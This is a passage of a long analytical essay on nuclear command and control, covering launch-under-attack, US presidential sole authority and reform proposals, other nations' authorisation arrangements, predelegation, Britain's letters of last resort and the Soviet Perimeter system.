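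The objection is right that a bomber becomes safer when it takes off, while a stored warhead usually becomes easier to hit when it is moved from a tunnel to a lorry. The first hours of preparation may therefore be the most dangerous, which gives each side a reason to start early. The objection is weaker if a country has other forces that can survive an attack and reply without being reassembled, because it then has no need to race to prepare first.

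### China and India shorten the delay

China is moving away from its old practice. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) reports that China has probably loaded more than 100 solid-fuel missiles into three new silo fields. It also reports progress towards early-warning counterstrike, the Chinese term for launch under attack.

The reported speed of China's sensors would suit an early-warning counterstrike. According to the Pentagon, Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre can receive the alert within three to four minutes. Those times are similar to the times for the first steps in Blair's American schedule. The Pentagon also reports that in December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a force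 would have to do in such a counterstrike.

A missile in a silo may not have a warhead on it. The *SIPRI Yearbook 2025*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimated that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025, of which only about 24 were deployed with operational forces. If China plans to use the silos for early-warning counterstrike, it will have to keep warheads on at least some of those missiles in peacetime, because there would not be time to bring them from storage in the mountains and still launch within half an hour.

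In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Early-warning counterstrike is compatible with that promise only if the warning is correct. Under the old system, a false alarm would have ended before the warheads reached the missiles. The newer evidence also makes it less certain that Arceneaux's classification of China as assertive applies to the silo force.

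The evidence about India is more indirect. India now puts some missiles in sealed canisters, which protect them on the move and let the army carry them with warheads already fitted. It also sends missile submarines to sea, where nobody can deliver a warhead after a crisis begins. SIPRI takes these changes as signs that India may be starting to mate some warheads with launchers in peacetime. In September 2025 India launched an Agni-Prime missile from a railway launcher, and its defence ministry emphasised the short reaction time.

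These facts show what the equipment allows, but not where the warheads are on an ordinary day. Vipin Narang had already argued in *Five Myths about India's Nuclear Posture* (2013) that India kept part of its force much readier than most outsiders believed, so the shift may be older than the new missiles. The shift also makes India's remaining safeguards more important, because once a crew has a complete weapon, a code lock or a second approver must provide the check that a missing part used to provide.

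### What an alert takes away

Paul Bracken, a scholar of organisations and strategy, explained in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) why preparation may be less reversible than it looks. In peacetime, the safeguards against using nuclear weapons include holding them in storage, keeping units at their home bases and requiring extra permission for each step. These safeguards also slow a force down, so raising the alert level means removing them one after another. Much of the protection against a mistake is therefore gone by the time leaders face their hardest decision.

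Bracken's second step is that each side uses sensors to watch the other for signs of preparation, so a precaution by one side becomes a warning to the other, which then raises its own alert. He compared this with the mobilisations of 1914, when governments took measures that each could defend as a precaution but that together made war harder to avoid.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force tried to protect its fighters by sending single-seat interceptors to scattered airfields with nuclear weapons aboard. This gave a lone pilot control of a weapon, so the two-person rule no longer applied. Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety* that a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, then shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear, and the sabotage alarm spread to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take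 off. The pilots knew there would be no drills at that alert level, so they believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

The alert had made an error more dangerous by removing its most likely innocent explanation. Three other examples fit Bracken's first step: the improvised launch centre at Malmstrom, NORAD's weaker standard of evidence in a crisis, and the expected removal of Russia's coded locks.

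Substantial evidence also suggests that forces can get ready without being committed. SAC flew about 2,000 airborne-alert missions during the Cuban crisis without losing an armed bomber, and no crew on either side is known to have used a nuclear weapon without permission. The Soviet Union did not visibly match the American alerts of 1962 and October 1973 with its long-range forces. In February 2022, President Putin announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces. American officials said they saw little change on the ground. They kept their own alert level the same and postponed a Minuteman test.

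Governments can therefore choose not to answer one alert with another, so Bracken's spiral is possible but not inevitable. But these cases are only a weak test of it, because the two sides never brought their nuclear forces to full readiness at the same time.

His first step also applies more to some safeguards than to others. Moving warheads out of storage during an alert removes the barrier that storage provided, but sending bombers to a turning point leaves the decisive barrier in place, because the crews still need an order to go on. A lock whose code arrives only with the launch order also remains a barrier during an alert, provided that nobody sends the code early to save time.

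## The leader who needs nobody's agreement

A missile crew cannot fire without a code from outside, and the Pentagon war room may not send that code without an order from the president. The president's power to give that order, known as sole authority, combines two rules: only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and the president needs nobody's agreement to do so. The first rule alone protects against a rogue commander, because a president who needed a second official's agreement would still be the only person who could start a launch. The United States nevertheless adopted both rules together in 1948.

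### How one person came to decide

President Truman took control of the atomic bomb after the United States had used it twice. He had done little to direct those bombings, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". On 10 August 1945 Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready about a week later. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. Japan had offered to surrender that morning, and Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Knight-Boyle treats Marshall's note as the first exercise of presidential authority over nuclear use.

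In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted the military to hold the country's atomic bombs. President Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Nuclear weapons had no locks then, so anyone who held a bomb could set it off. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". Under that wording, the generals had no say in the decision, and the president's judgement was the only test of whether a bomb should be used.

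Sole authority therefore began as negative control. Its main justification later became positive control, because one person can answer a surprise attack faster than a committee.

The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons rests on policy and on the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. In November 1950 the White House declared that by law only the president could authorise the use of the bomb. Alex Wellerstein, in a paper for the Nautilus Institute, points out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not cover use. It let the president transfer weapons from a civilian commission to the armed forces. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2019 that no statute limited the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon reaffirmed the president's sole authority in a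 report to Congress in November 2024.

### Who wakes whom

In 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first congressional hearing on launch authority since 1976. Feaver, one of the witnesses, distinguished cases where the military wakes the president because sensors indicate an attack from cases where the president wakes the military to order a strike.

The president needs to decide quickly almost only when an attack has been reported. If the president wants to launch under attack, finding a second official could take up the six minutes or so available for a decision. But not every reported attack requires such speed. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that launching on warning matters only in a large surprise attack, before bombers have gone on alert and extra submarines have put to sea. In a crisis, with those forces already dispersed,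 many more weapons would survive.

In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. She also describes "decide under attack", a proposal in which the president would choose a response immediately but order the military to wait until a set time before carrying it out. The delay would leave time to discover a mistake or obtain another approval. She doubts that the military would adopt it, because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies.

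Moniz and Nunn argue in their Nuclear Threat Initiative paper that the case for speed rests mainly on Russia, which keeps many long-range missiles ready for prompt launch. They expect a war with China to begin with conventional weapons and develop over days or months. They consider other threats, such as North Korea's, too small or too slow to create the same pressure.

When the president initiates a decision about using nuclear weapons, there are usually no incoming warheads and the president can choose when to act. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, thinks this would most likely happen in a crisis with a nuclear-armed enemy or in a regional war that had escalated further than anyone expected. In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, Rudesill compares a likely nuclear decision to the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which officials debated beforehand in the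 National Security Council. If a decision takes three days, spending ten more minutes to consult a second official lengthens it by less than 0.25 per cent. During an attack, the same ten minutes would take up a third of a Russian land-based missile's flight time.

Pre-emption is harder to classify. Suppose intelligence agencies report that North Korea is about to fire a nuclear missile, and the president wants to destroy it on the ground with a nuclear weapon. This would be first use, but the deadline might be real. A rule that restricts first use could make an exception for imminent attacks, but then somebody has to decide what counts as imminent. If the president alone decides, a reckless president can escape the rule by declaring that an attack is coming.

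Blair writes that the basic launch steps are the same for first use and retaliation. He mentions one difference at sea, where submarines that received an order without any earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm it. Their crews would check that the order was genuine but would not assess the president's reasons for it.

### What advisers and officers can do

According to Blair, the defence secretary's only part in a launch is to give advice if asked, although many people believe the secretary has to confirm the order. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 puts the secretary between the president and the commanders in the chain of command, but Blair points out that it also lets the president direct otherwise. The president can give the order directly to the war room, which a one-star general or admiral heads, though the senior officer on duty is normally a colonel.

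Kehler says that officers who received an unexpected order would ask why the president was calling and bring senior officials into the conversation. They would begin by saying they needed more information, not by refusing. Feaver testified that a president would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process. Such informal joint approval probably works best against an irrational order given when there is no crisis. Weaver worries more about a president who acts erratically during a war, when an order would seem less strange.

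Officers also have a legal duty to disobey unlawful orders. Kehler and the serving head of Strategic Command both cited this duty in 2017 to reassure the public. Under the law of armed conflict, a nuclear strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose.

But an order can be lawful and still be a terrible mistake. Lawyers have already approved the options in the president's book, so an officer would usually have to argue that the circumstances made an approved plan illegal. The proportionality rule also permits enormous destruction. In Weaver's example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if it saved 170 million Americans. He adds that a president would have to demonstrate this to the lawyers. Knight-Boyle replies that the officers carrying out the order, who are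 not lawyers, would make the final judgement, and that a court could rule only afterwards.

Very few officers would know enough to refuse. Launch crews underground cannot tell why the president has given an order, so the duty to refuse falls on the war room and the head of Strategic Command. According to Blair, the war room normally sends an order straight to the crews, and Strategic Command receives it at the same time. Its commander could try to cancel the order, but almost certainly too late, and could withhold it only if Strategic Command had taken over the war room's duties. Once the president has chosen an option, the few people in the war room therefore have the last chance to refuse, and they have only a couple of minutes to do so.

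An officer who disobeys an order that turns out to be lawful can face up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. The president can also dismiss anyone who stands in the way. When senators asked Kehler whether a president could ignore a military lawyer who called an order illegal, he said that this would be a "very interesting constitutional situation" (Singh, 2018, *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*).

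Senior officials have tried to improvise their own check on the president. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave similar advice in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term. Officers were not obliged to follow these instructions, and even if they had consulted Schlesinger or Milley, neither man might have had a legal way to stop the president.

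The constitutional ways to remove a president are too slow. The 25th Amendment lets the vice president take over with the written agreement of a majority of the cabinet, while impeachment needs votes in both houses of Congress. Singh doubts that fear of impeachment would restrain a president contemplating first use. He cites an experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which most Americans supported a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians in an Iranian city and spare American troops.

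Wellerstein asks why anyone who trusts officers to stop a bad order would object to making that check formal. Currently, an officer who hesitates has to decide alone whether doing so is a duty or a crime.

### A second signature

In 2017 Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, proposed that two officials should have to confirm a first-use order. The defence secretary would confirm that the order was valid and came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The rule would not apply under enemy attack.

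This would block a forged order, which Blair considers a growing danger because hackers might imitate a president's commands. It would also block an order that the attorney general considered illegal, so duty officers would not have to judge legality themselves. Neither official would be asked to decide whether a lawful strike was wise. Blair warns that the legal certificate could become a rubber stamp unless the government worked out much firmer guidelines beforehand.

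Confirming the source of an order might take a minute or two over a secure line. The legal question could take much longer if the facts were in dispute, but with first use there would usually be time.

The plan can also work after the loss of a participant, because each official could name someone else to act. Suppose staff can reach each person in time on 80 per cent of occasions, independently of the others. They would reach both officials on only 64 per cent of occasions. If each official had two deputies, staff could fill both roles on about 98 per cent. An attack on Washington could kill the officials and their deputies together, but the rule would no longer apply under attack.

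The plan's main weakness is that the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. Knight-Boyle thinks a defence secretary is therefore unlikely to be much of a check. That is too pessimistic if the president is acting on a sudden impulse, since finding a more compliant official takes time and alerts other people. But it is probably right if a determined president has filled both posts with loyalists in advance.

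Representative Scott Peters introduced a simpler version in May 2025. His bill would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. It should be quicker than the Betts–Waxman plan because it requires reaching only one official, but it would lose the attorney general's separate opinion.

Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed requiring approval from officials whom the president cannot dismiss. Under their 2018 plan, as Wellerstein summarises it, the military could carry out a nuclear order only if the first two people in the line of succession agreed, usually the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The Speaker often belongs to the opposing party, which makes the check more independent but deadlock more likely. If staff could not reach these officials within a reasonable time, the president would regain sole authority.

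Returning the decision to one person in this way gives an enemy less reason to kill the approvers, because their deaths would not prevent a reply. But it also gives a president who wants to avoid the approvers a reason to make little effort to reach them. The war room, rather than the president, would therefore have to phone them and decide when to stop trying.

### Asking Congress

Other proposals would require Congress to approve the first use of nuclear weapons. In 1972 the Senate voted 68 to 10 against an amendment by Senator William Fulbright that would have barred first use without congressional approval or a declaration of war. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu revived the idea in a 2017 bill, which they reintroduced in January 2025. The 2017 version would have allowed first use only after a declaration of war that expressly authorised it, but the president could still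 have responded to a nuclear attack without asking Congress.

The Markey–Lieu bill would block more strikes than the Betts–Waxman plan, because Congress could refuse a lawful strike that it considered unwise. It would also be much slower, since a vote by both houses could take days. The debate would reveal to an enemy what the United States was considering. Congress has hundreds of members, so the loss of a few would not matter. But if one house voted yes and the other no, the president could not act.

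Wellerstein regards such bills as disguised bans on first use, because he thinks none of their supporters expects Congress to say yes. He also notes that they would not prevent every rash use of nuclear weapons. If terrorists set off a nuclear bomb, or a small state fired a single missile that failed in flight, the president might be free to retaliate on any scale. Blair points out that once Congress had given its authorisation, the president alone would make later decisions, even if the crisis had changed since the vote.

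A smaller group could act faster. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that first use should require majority consent from a committee of congressional leaders. His list contains 14 posts, so eight people would have to agree. If six members were unavailable, the committee could still approve a strike, but only unanimously. Assembling it might take hours, although its members could follow a crisis as it developed.

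Moniz and Nunn proposed in their Nuclear Threat Initiative paper that the whole Congress should authorise first use unless an attack on the United States or its allies had begun or was imminent. They also wanted a permanent council of congressional leaders to consult regularly with the president, because trust is hard to build during a crisis. Regular consultation answers the objection that Congress would be unprepared, but the president might still decide what was imminent.

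Rudesill would regulate how the president decides without giving anyone a veto. He suggests a law, modelled on the rules for covert action, that would require officials to compare nuclear and non-nuclear options whenever no attack was imminent. He wants Congress to write the rules because a president can waive those made by presidents. He admits that the law might not stop a determined president, but it would give officers firmer grounds for resisting an order issued without the required steps.

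None of these ideas has come close to becoming law. The Markey–Lieu bill attracted 81 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate in 2017–19, but neither chamber voted on it. Dumbacher reports that few members have signed on to the more recent bills and expects little progress, although 61 per cent of Americans said in a poll that sole authority made them uncomfortable. The 2025 bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

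### The case for leaving the president alone

Supporters of sole authority begin with deterrence. If several people had to agree before the United States could carry out a threat, an enemy might hope to kill one of them, expect them to disagree, or attack while they were still arguing. Singh cites the 1991 Gulf War, when Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. Under the Markey–Lieu bill, a president could not credibly make that threat without an open vote in Congress. However, the administration had privately ruled out nuclear use, so the bill would have prevented a bluff. Analysts disagree about whether the bluff worked.

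The deterrence argument is much weaker against a rule that requires only two officials to agree to first use. The president could still retaliate alone, and an enemy could not count on the president's own appointees to refuse.

Allies present a similar problem. The United States promises to defend countries that have no nuclear weapons, in some cases by using its own first. If those allies lost confidence in the promise, they might build their own nuclear weapons. Dumbacher writes that these allies want the United States to remain committed to using nuclear weapons against enemies who inflict extreme damage.

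Allies have also feared that an American president would use nuclear weapons too readily. In late 1950 Truman said that nuclear use in Korea was under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, travelled to Washington to ask him for a written promise to consult Britain. Truman refused, and agreed only to state that he wished to keep Attlee informed. In 1962 the United States and Britain said they would consult their NATO allies before using nuclear weapons "if time permits". Requiring a second American official's approval would not give allies a say, but it might ease some of their fear.

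Another argument for sole authority is that it protects civilian control. During the Cold War, several presidents resisted generals who were more willing to use nuclear weapons. A military veto would give officers power over an elected leader. The proposals for a second signature avoid this by choosing civilians as the second signatory, and an added approver can only prevent a strike, not order one. Knight-Boyle objects that a cabinet member is unelected, but so are the colonels and generals on whom the present system relies to question an order.

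The constitutional objection is serious and unsettled. The Articles of Confederation gave Congress the power to direct military operations, and the framers of the Constitution left that power out. Singh infers from this that the choice of weapons in a war belongs to the president as commander-in-chief. But the Constitution also lets Congress declare war and make rules for the armed forces. Allan Ides, a law professor whom Singh quotes, argued that a complete ban on first use would be constitutional. Rudesill adds that Congress already regulates how presidents approve covert action and foreign surveillance. Courts have usually declined to settle disputes over war powers, so they might never settle this one.

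A president could avoid a conflict with Congress by requiring the second signature through an executive order. But the same president or a successor could cancel the order, and Congress could not easily make the requirement permanent without reopening the constitutional dispute.

Supporters of sole authority also warn that a president and a second official might deadlock. During an attack, deadlock could prevent any reply before the missiles landed, which is a good reason to exempt retaliation from a rule requiring the second official's agreement. If the president were considering first use, deadlock would leave the United States with its conventional forces and time to reconsider. It could still be dangerous if the country were losing a war or an enemy were about to launch.

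Singh opposes giving Congress a share in the decision but supports requiring a second signature within the executive, which he says would give presidents political and legal cover. But a president who expects the attorney general to stop a bad order may take less care before giving it. Sagan described this kind of shirking among people who share responsibility for safety.

### Arrangements in other countries

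Most public accounts of other countries' systems come from scholars and former officials. The table follows Wellerstein's 2019 survey.

| Country | Who appears to decide | What outsiders do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The prime minister | How the procedure works in detail |
| France | The president, with a senior military aide who holds half of the codes | Whether the aide could also start the process |
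| Russia | At least two of the president, defence minister and chief of the general staff | Whether the president must be one of them |
| China | The heads of two committees, a single person in 2019 | How the approvals work in practice |
| India | The prime minister, as head of a political council | Whether anyone else must consent |
| Pakistan | The prime minister, as head of the National Command Authority | Whether anyone else must consent |

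Britain's system is the closest to the American one. British officials have worked to ensure that the military has no discretion once the prime minister gives an order.

Singh describes the systems of India, Pakistan and China as more collective, and France's as highly centralised. The accounts differ partly because some countries have councils that discuss nuclear use, and council members do not necessarily have a veto. Formal authority in Pakistan passed from the president to the prime minister in 2010, but the army controls the programme, so the law may be a poor guide to who would decide.

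Russia's reported system is the clearest case of joint approval at the top, but its value depends on whether the president must be one of the two people who approve, which no outsider has confirmed. If any two of the three briefcases are enough, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff could order a nuclear strike without the president. That would guard against a reckless leader but revive the danger that worried Truman in 1948. If the president must be one of the two, the system resembles the American proposals for a second signature.

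China's arrangement stops working as a check when one person heads both committees. Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, reportedly requires both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree to their use, and has another minister take the second role if one person holds both posts.

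## Retaliation that waits, is delegated or is automatic

Requiring a second leader's agreement guards against a reckless order, but it gives an enemy another person whose death could prevent retaliation. A decapitation strike becomes more tempting as the power to order a launch is held in fewer places.

In the earlier example, four command posts each have an even chance of surviving an attack. At least one survives 94 per cent of the time, but the chance of a reply falls to 69 per cent if two posts have to agree and to 6 per cent if all four do.

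Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, uses network theory to explain why governments accept this risk. The internet has many small hubs with several paths between them, so it keeps working after losing a large share of its hubs. A network with a few large hubs is more efficient and easier to control, but it can fail after losing very few of them. Nuclear command depends on a few posts with few links between them. Schneider considers this fragility a deliberate choice, because it helps prevent rogue officers or politicians from starting a launch.

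Attacking the command system also takes far fewer warheads than attacking the missiles. Blair wrote that a few dozen Soviet warheads, aimed at the right command posts and transmitters, could have crippled the American system. Destroying 400 Minuteman missiles would take 800 warheads if each silo required two. The smaller attack would also threaten the submarines' ability to retaliate, because their crews need an order too.

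A government that fears decapitation but does not want to launch under attack can wait and rely on whatever survives. It can also authorize subordinates to fire, or build equipment that passes on the order when no person can.

### Waiting for the warheads to land

Submarines make it possible to ride out an attack. Blair writes that they can survive for days, weeks or months, but that the command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. During the Cold War, the best hope of sending an order after such a strike was Looking Glass, an aircraft that circled over the middle of the United States day and night with a general aboard.

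Blair served for a time as a support officer for Looking Glass and was dismayed by its weaknesses. The plane's most reliable radios had a short range. For long-range messages, it trailed a three-mile antenna that tended to jam as it unwound. Studies also predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would, within minutes, leave the pilot unable to steer. The military has since protected command aircraft against the pulse, but Blair thought in 2020 that cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were creating new weaknesses.

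He nevertheless wanted the United States to give up launch under attack and build a command system that could survive. He was concerned about false alarms, but also that a president with only minutes to think could give a terrible order even if the warning was correct. A retired general told Blair that he had stood beside President Carter during an exercise in which Carter, angered by a limited Soviet strike, ordered a massive counterattack. That order all but guaranteed that the Soviets would launch their remaining missiles.

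Blair also argued that launching under attack is becoming harder. Cruise missiles from submarines near the coast might arrive without warning, and some newer missiles change course in flight, so nobody can predict where they will land. A president might therefore have no time to launch when an enemy was trying hardest to destroy the command system.

The military case for keeping the option is that silos cannot move, but an enemy who knows the missiles may launch before its warheads arrive cannot count on destroying them. Ford quotes a Strategic Command spokesman who said that a rapid response "complicates an opponent's pre-emptive strike planning". Ford also cites an earlier book in which Blair himself accepted that readiness on both sides had reduced the penalty for letting the other side move first.

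This argument requires the enemy to believe that a president would fire on a warning that might be false. Herman Kahn, a leading nuclear strategist of the Cold War, doubted it. He called such plans a façade and wrote that "the buttons are not really connected".

Blair's account of the command system poses a more serious problem for his own proposal. If the network would collapse within minutes, a president who gave up prompt launch today might lose both the silo missiles and the ability to order any other weapons fired. The repairs would therefore have to come first. Presidential guidance from 2013, which Blair says was still in force in 2020, took a middle position, directing the Pentagon to rely less on launch under attack but keep it available.

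### Deciding early and firing later

Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, argued for "decide under attack", the proposal to order retaliation immediately but carry it out later. He proposed that the forces wait a few hours, then retaliate with submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off immediately and any surviving silo missiles.

| | President fires at once | President gives no order | President orders a delayed reply |
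|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | The United States replies | It may be unable to reply | It replies hours later, even if the president is dead |
| The warning is false | Nuclear war begins by mistake | The alarm ends as a close call | The president cancels the order |

Winnefeld's case depends on his judgment, after watching many exercises, that a president would very likely be uncertain during the few minutes available. An uncertain president who thinks the only choices are to fire now or do nothing could make either of the disastrous mistakes in the table. The delay would also let a president who survived a real attack change the response as better information arrived.

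He sees only one remaining danger, which would require a false warning, a presidential order, and then either the loss of the entire command system in peacetime or the incapacity of a president with no successor at hand. He calls the odds of this combination minuscule. He is too confident, because the events may share a cause. An intruder who can put a false attack on the warning screens may also be able to block the message that cancels the retaliation.

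A cancellation could also reach most of the force and miss one submarine. This risk depends on who holds the order during the delay, which Winnefeld does not specify. If the submarines hold it, it will survive the destruction of every command post, but a cancellation has to reach every crew. If the command posts hold it, one call can stop it, but a post must survive for several hours to send the order.

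Because the order would already be aboard, silence would lead to an attack. The bombers of the 1950s had the opposite default and turned back if they heard nothing. Winnefeld's default has some justification, since communications should still work after a false alarm, so a long silence would be evidence of a real attack.

His plan is clearly better than firing at once on a doubtful warning. It is harder to compare with waiting and giving no order until the facts are clear. Suppose that one in ten of the alarms that reach the president is real, and that a real attack has a 50 per cent chance of leaving nobody able to order retaliation. Waiting would never cause a mistaken launch, but it would lead to a failure to retaliate after 5 per cent of alarms.

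Suppose that a delayed order, as in Winnefeld's plan, has a 1 per cent chance of being carried out despite a cancellation, and that a real attack has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it from being carried out. If one alarm in ten is real, the plan cuts failures to retaliate from 5 per cent of alarms under simple waiting to 0.5 per cent, but 0.9 per cent of alarms lead to a mistaken launch. The plan is then better than simple waiting if a failure to retaliate is more than a fifth as bad as a mistaken launch. If only one alarm in 100 is real, a failure would have to be more than twice as bad. All the known alarms were false, so simple waiting may be the better choice in peacetime. Winnefeld's plan becomes more attractive in a crisis, when a real attack is more likely.

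Winnefeld's plan would keep the silo missiles and let a president who felt certain fire them immediately, so the launch deadline would remain. But an uncertain president could let the deadline pass without fearing that the country would lose its chance to retaliate.

### De-alerting and the race to undo it

De-alerting would remove the deadline by making a quick launch physically impossible. Ford describes proposals that would force leaders to wait hours, days or months before firing. Submarines might go to sea without the guidance sets for their missiles. Using the safety switch in each silo would add only a few minutes.

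Ford, a former State Department official, objects that these proposals concentrate on the time between a warning and the arrival of warheads. He also wants leaders in a crisis to have as long as possible before they must take a step that looks like preparation for a first strike. In a race to restore weapons, whichever side finishes first may be tempted to attack while the other is still unprepared.

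Inspection would not solve this problem. If each country could see the other restoring its weapons, that could start the race. If neither could see, each would have a reason to keep a few missiles ready in secret. Ford thinks the most dangerous case might be one in which both cheated and each believed the other had no missiles ready. One might then attack, expecting no immediate retaliation, and set off a large nuclear exchange.

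Blair accepted part of this criticism. Ford quotes him as writing that countries in a crisis would be prone to "breakneck re-alerting". Blair proposed keeping some forces ready and the inactive weapons well protected, so that neither side would gain much by finishing re-alerting first.

The race matters less if the delay is short. Returning a missile to alert only has to take longer than an incoming missile's flight to prevent a launch on a false alarm. If it took an hour, the country that started first would gain an hour at most, whereas it might gain days if warheads had to be fetched from distant stores. But Ford points out that a measure as simple as a switch is easy to reverse and almost impossible for an opponent to verify. Short delays therefore protect a country against its own false alarms without reassuring its opponent much.

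Ford wanted to keep alert levels unchanged but reduce the incentive to launch quickly. He called for missile defences and, above all, for command links that could survive an attack, so that riding one out would be a credible choice. He and Blair disagreed about the alert status of the missiles but wanted the same improvement to the command system. Winnefeld's proposal, made nine years after Ford's paper, avoids most of Ford's objections because it delays the order but keeps the weapons ready.

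### Permission given in advance

Eisenhower dealt with the risk of decapitation through predelegation. Burr (2001) dates Eisenhower's first decisions to the mid-1950s, when he approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in US air defence. Burr also published Eisenhower's broader May 1957 guidelines for advance authorisation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the 1959 instructions covered an attack that made it impossible for the president and responsible defence officials to communicate immediately.

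Blair writes that presidents gave the permission to senior commanders, who passed it on to admirals and generals, generally of two-star rank, and that the general aboard Looking Glass also had it. A former deputy commander of Strategic Air Command told Blair that his authority would have let him order an all-out nuclear attack. Because the military also held the codes, an officer could have acted even if the conditions attached to the permission had not been met.

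McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy about this arrangement in a memorandum on inherited policies in January 1961, ten days after Kennedy took office. He wrote that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if a failure at either end of the line kept him from reaching the president. Bundy had identified the main weakness of predelegation, which is that an officer in the field cannot tell whether the president is dead or the telephone link is broken.

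Kennedy tightened control over weapons in Europe but did not withdraw Eisenhower's instructions. Blair says this was deliberate. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reported that the instructions stayed "basically the same" through the 1960s.

The *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), released in 2012, show an important change to standing orders code-named "Furtherance", which Defense Secretary Clark Clifford explained at the meeting. The orders told commanders what to do if the president had died or could not be found. According to the National Security Archive, the version then in force told them to launch a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China, even if the original attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible.

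At the meeting on 14 October 1968, President Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously recommended changing these orders. The National Security Archive reports that Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." The new version required a conventional response to a conventional attack and allowed a limited response against the country responsible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed with the change.

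The old orders were especially dangerous because they called for destroying both the Soviet Union and China with nuclear weapons if either attacked, even though the two had become open rivals by then. Advance instructions can easily become outdated in this way. A president can question or reject a bad plan during a crisis, but Furtherance was for cases in which no president could do so.

Blair writes that the predelegation arrangements covered confirmed nuclear strikes by an identified enemy. The revision shows that this cannot be true of Furtherance before October 1968, although it may describe later orders.

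Blair reports that President Clinton and Defense Secretary William Perry quietly withdrew the authority in about 1993, and that Perry confirmed this to him. They left the codes in military hands. But in March 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some predelegation still existed, and the White House declined to comment. Both accounts could be right if Clinton withdrew the main authority and kept some narrower permissions. Perry's confirmation makes Blair's account the stronger evidence for a large reduction, but not for a complete withdrawal.

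A president could also delegate the authority again within minutes. Blair expects that if a president chose to ride out an attack, somebody in the emergency conference would almost certainly ask whether to delegate. The president would then have to settle the terms in a hurry, and they might take effect almost at once.

### Britain's sealed letters

In case a strike kills Britain's leaders, the prime minister gives submarine captains sealed letters known as letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes four identical copies by hand, one for each missile submarine. Each copy stays in a safe on board, and the navy destroys it unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

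A captain may open the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that neither the prime minister nor a chosen deputy can give an order. Peter Hennessy, a historian of the British state, reports that the checks include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. He describes the options as retaliating, not retaliating, using the captain's own judgement, or placing the submarine under an ally's command.

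A letter that orders or forbids retaliation leaves the decision with an elected leader, unlike American predelegation, but one that tells the captain to use their own judgement comes close to predelegation. Even a letter forbidding retaliation can help to deter an attack, because its contents are secret and an enemy cannot rule out retaliation.

The prime minister has to write the letter without knowing who will attack, why, or what will be left to defend. Like Furtherance, the letter could become outdated, though writing a new one for each government limits its age. Another weakness is that the captain has to infer what has happened on land largely from silence, and everyone else involved in the launch depends on that conclusion. Nothing forces a submarine to fire quickly, so its crew can reduce this risk by listening for a long time before anyone opens the safe.

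### What the Soviet Union automated

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, to carry a launch order after the normal links had failed. Winnefeld calls it automated and contrasts it with his own plan, in which the president would remain in control. However, the most detailed accounts suggest that people also had a role in Perimeter.

Blair brought the system to wide public attention in 1993. Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear communications and later wrote a book about them. The journalist David Hoffman drew on Yarynich's account and other interviews for *The Dead Hand* (2009).

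These accounts agree that Perimeter uses command rockets, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. As a rocket flies over the country, it broadcasts launch orders to missiles whose ordinary communications no longer work. The Soviet Union tested the system in 1984 and put it into service in 1985.

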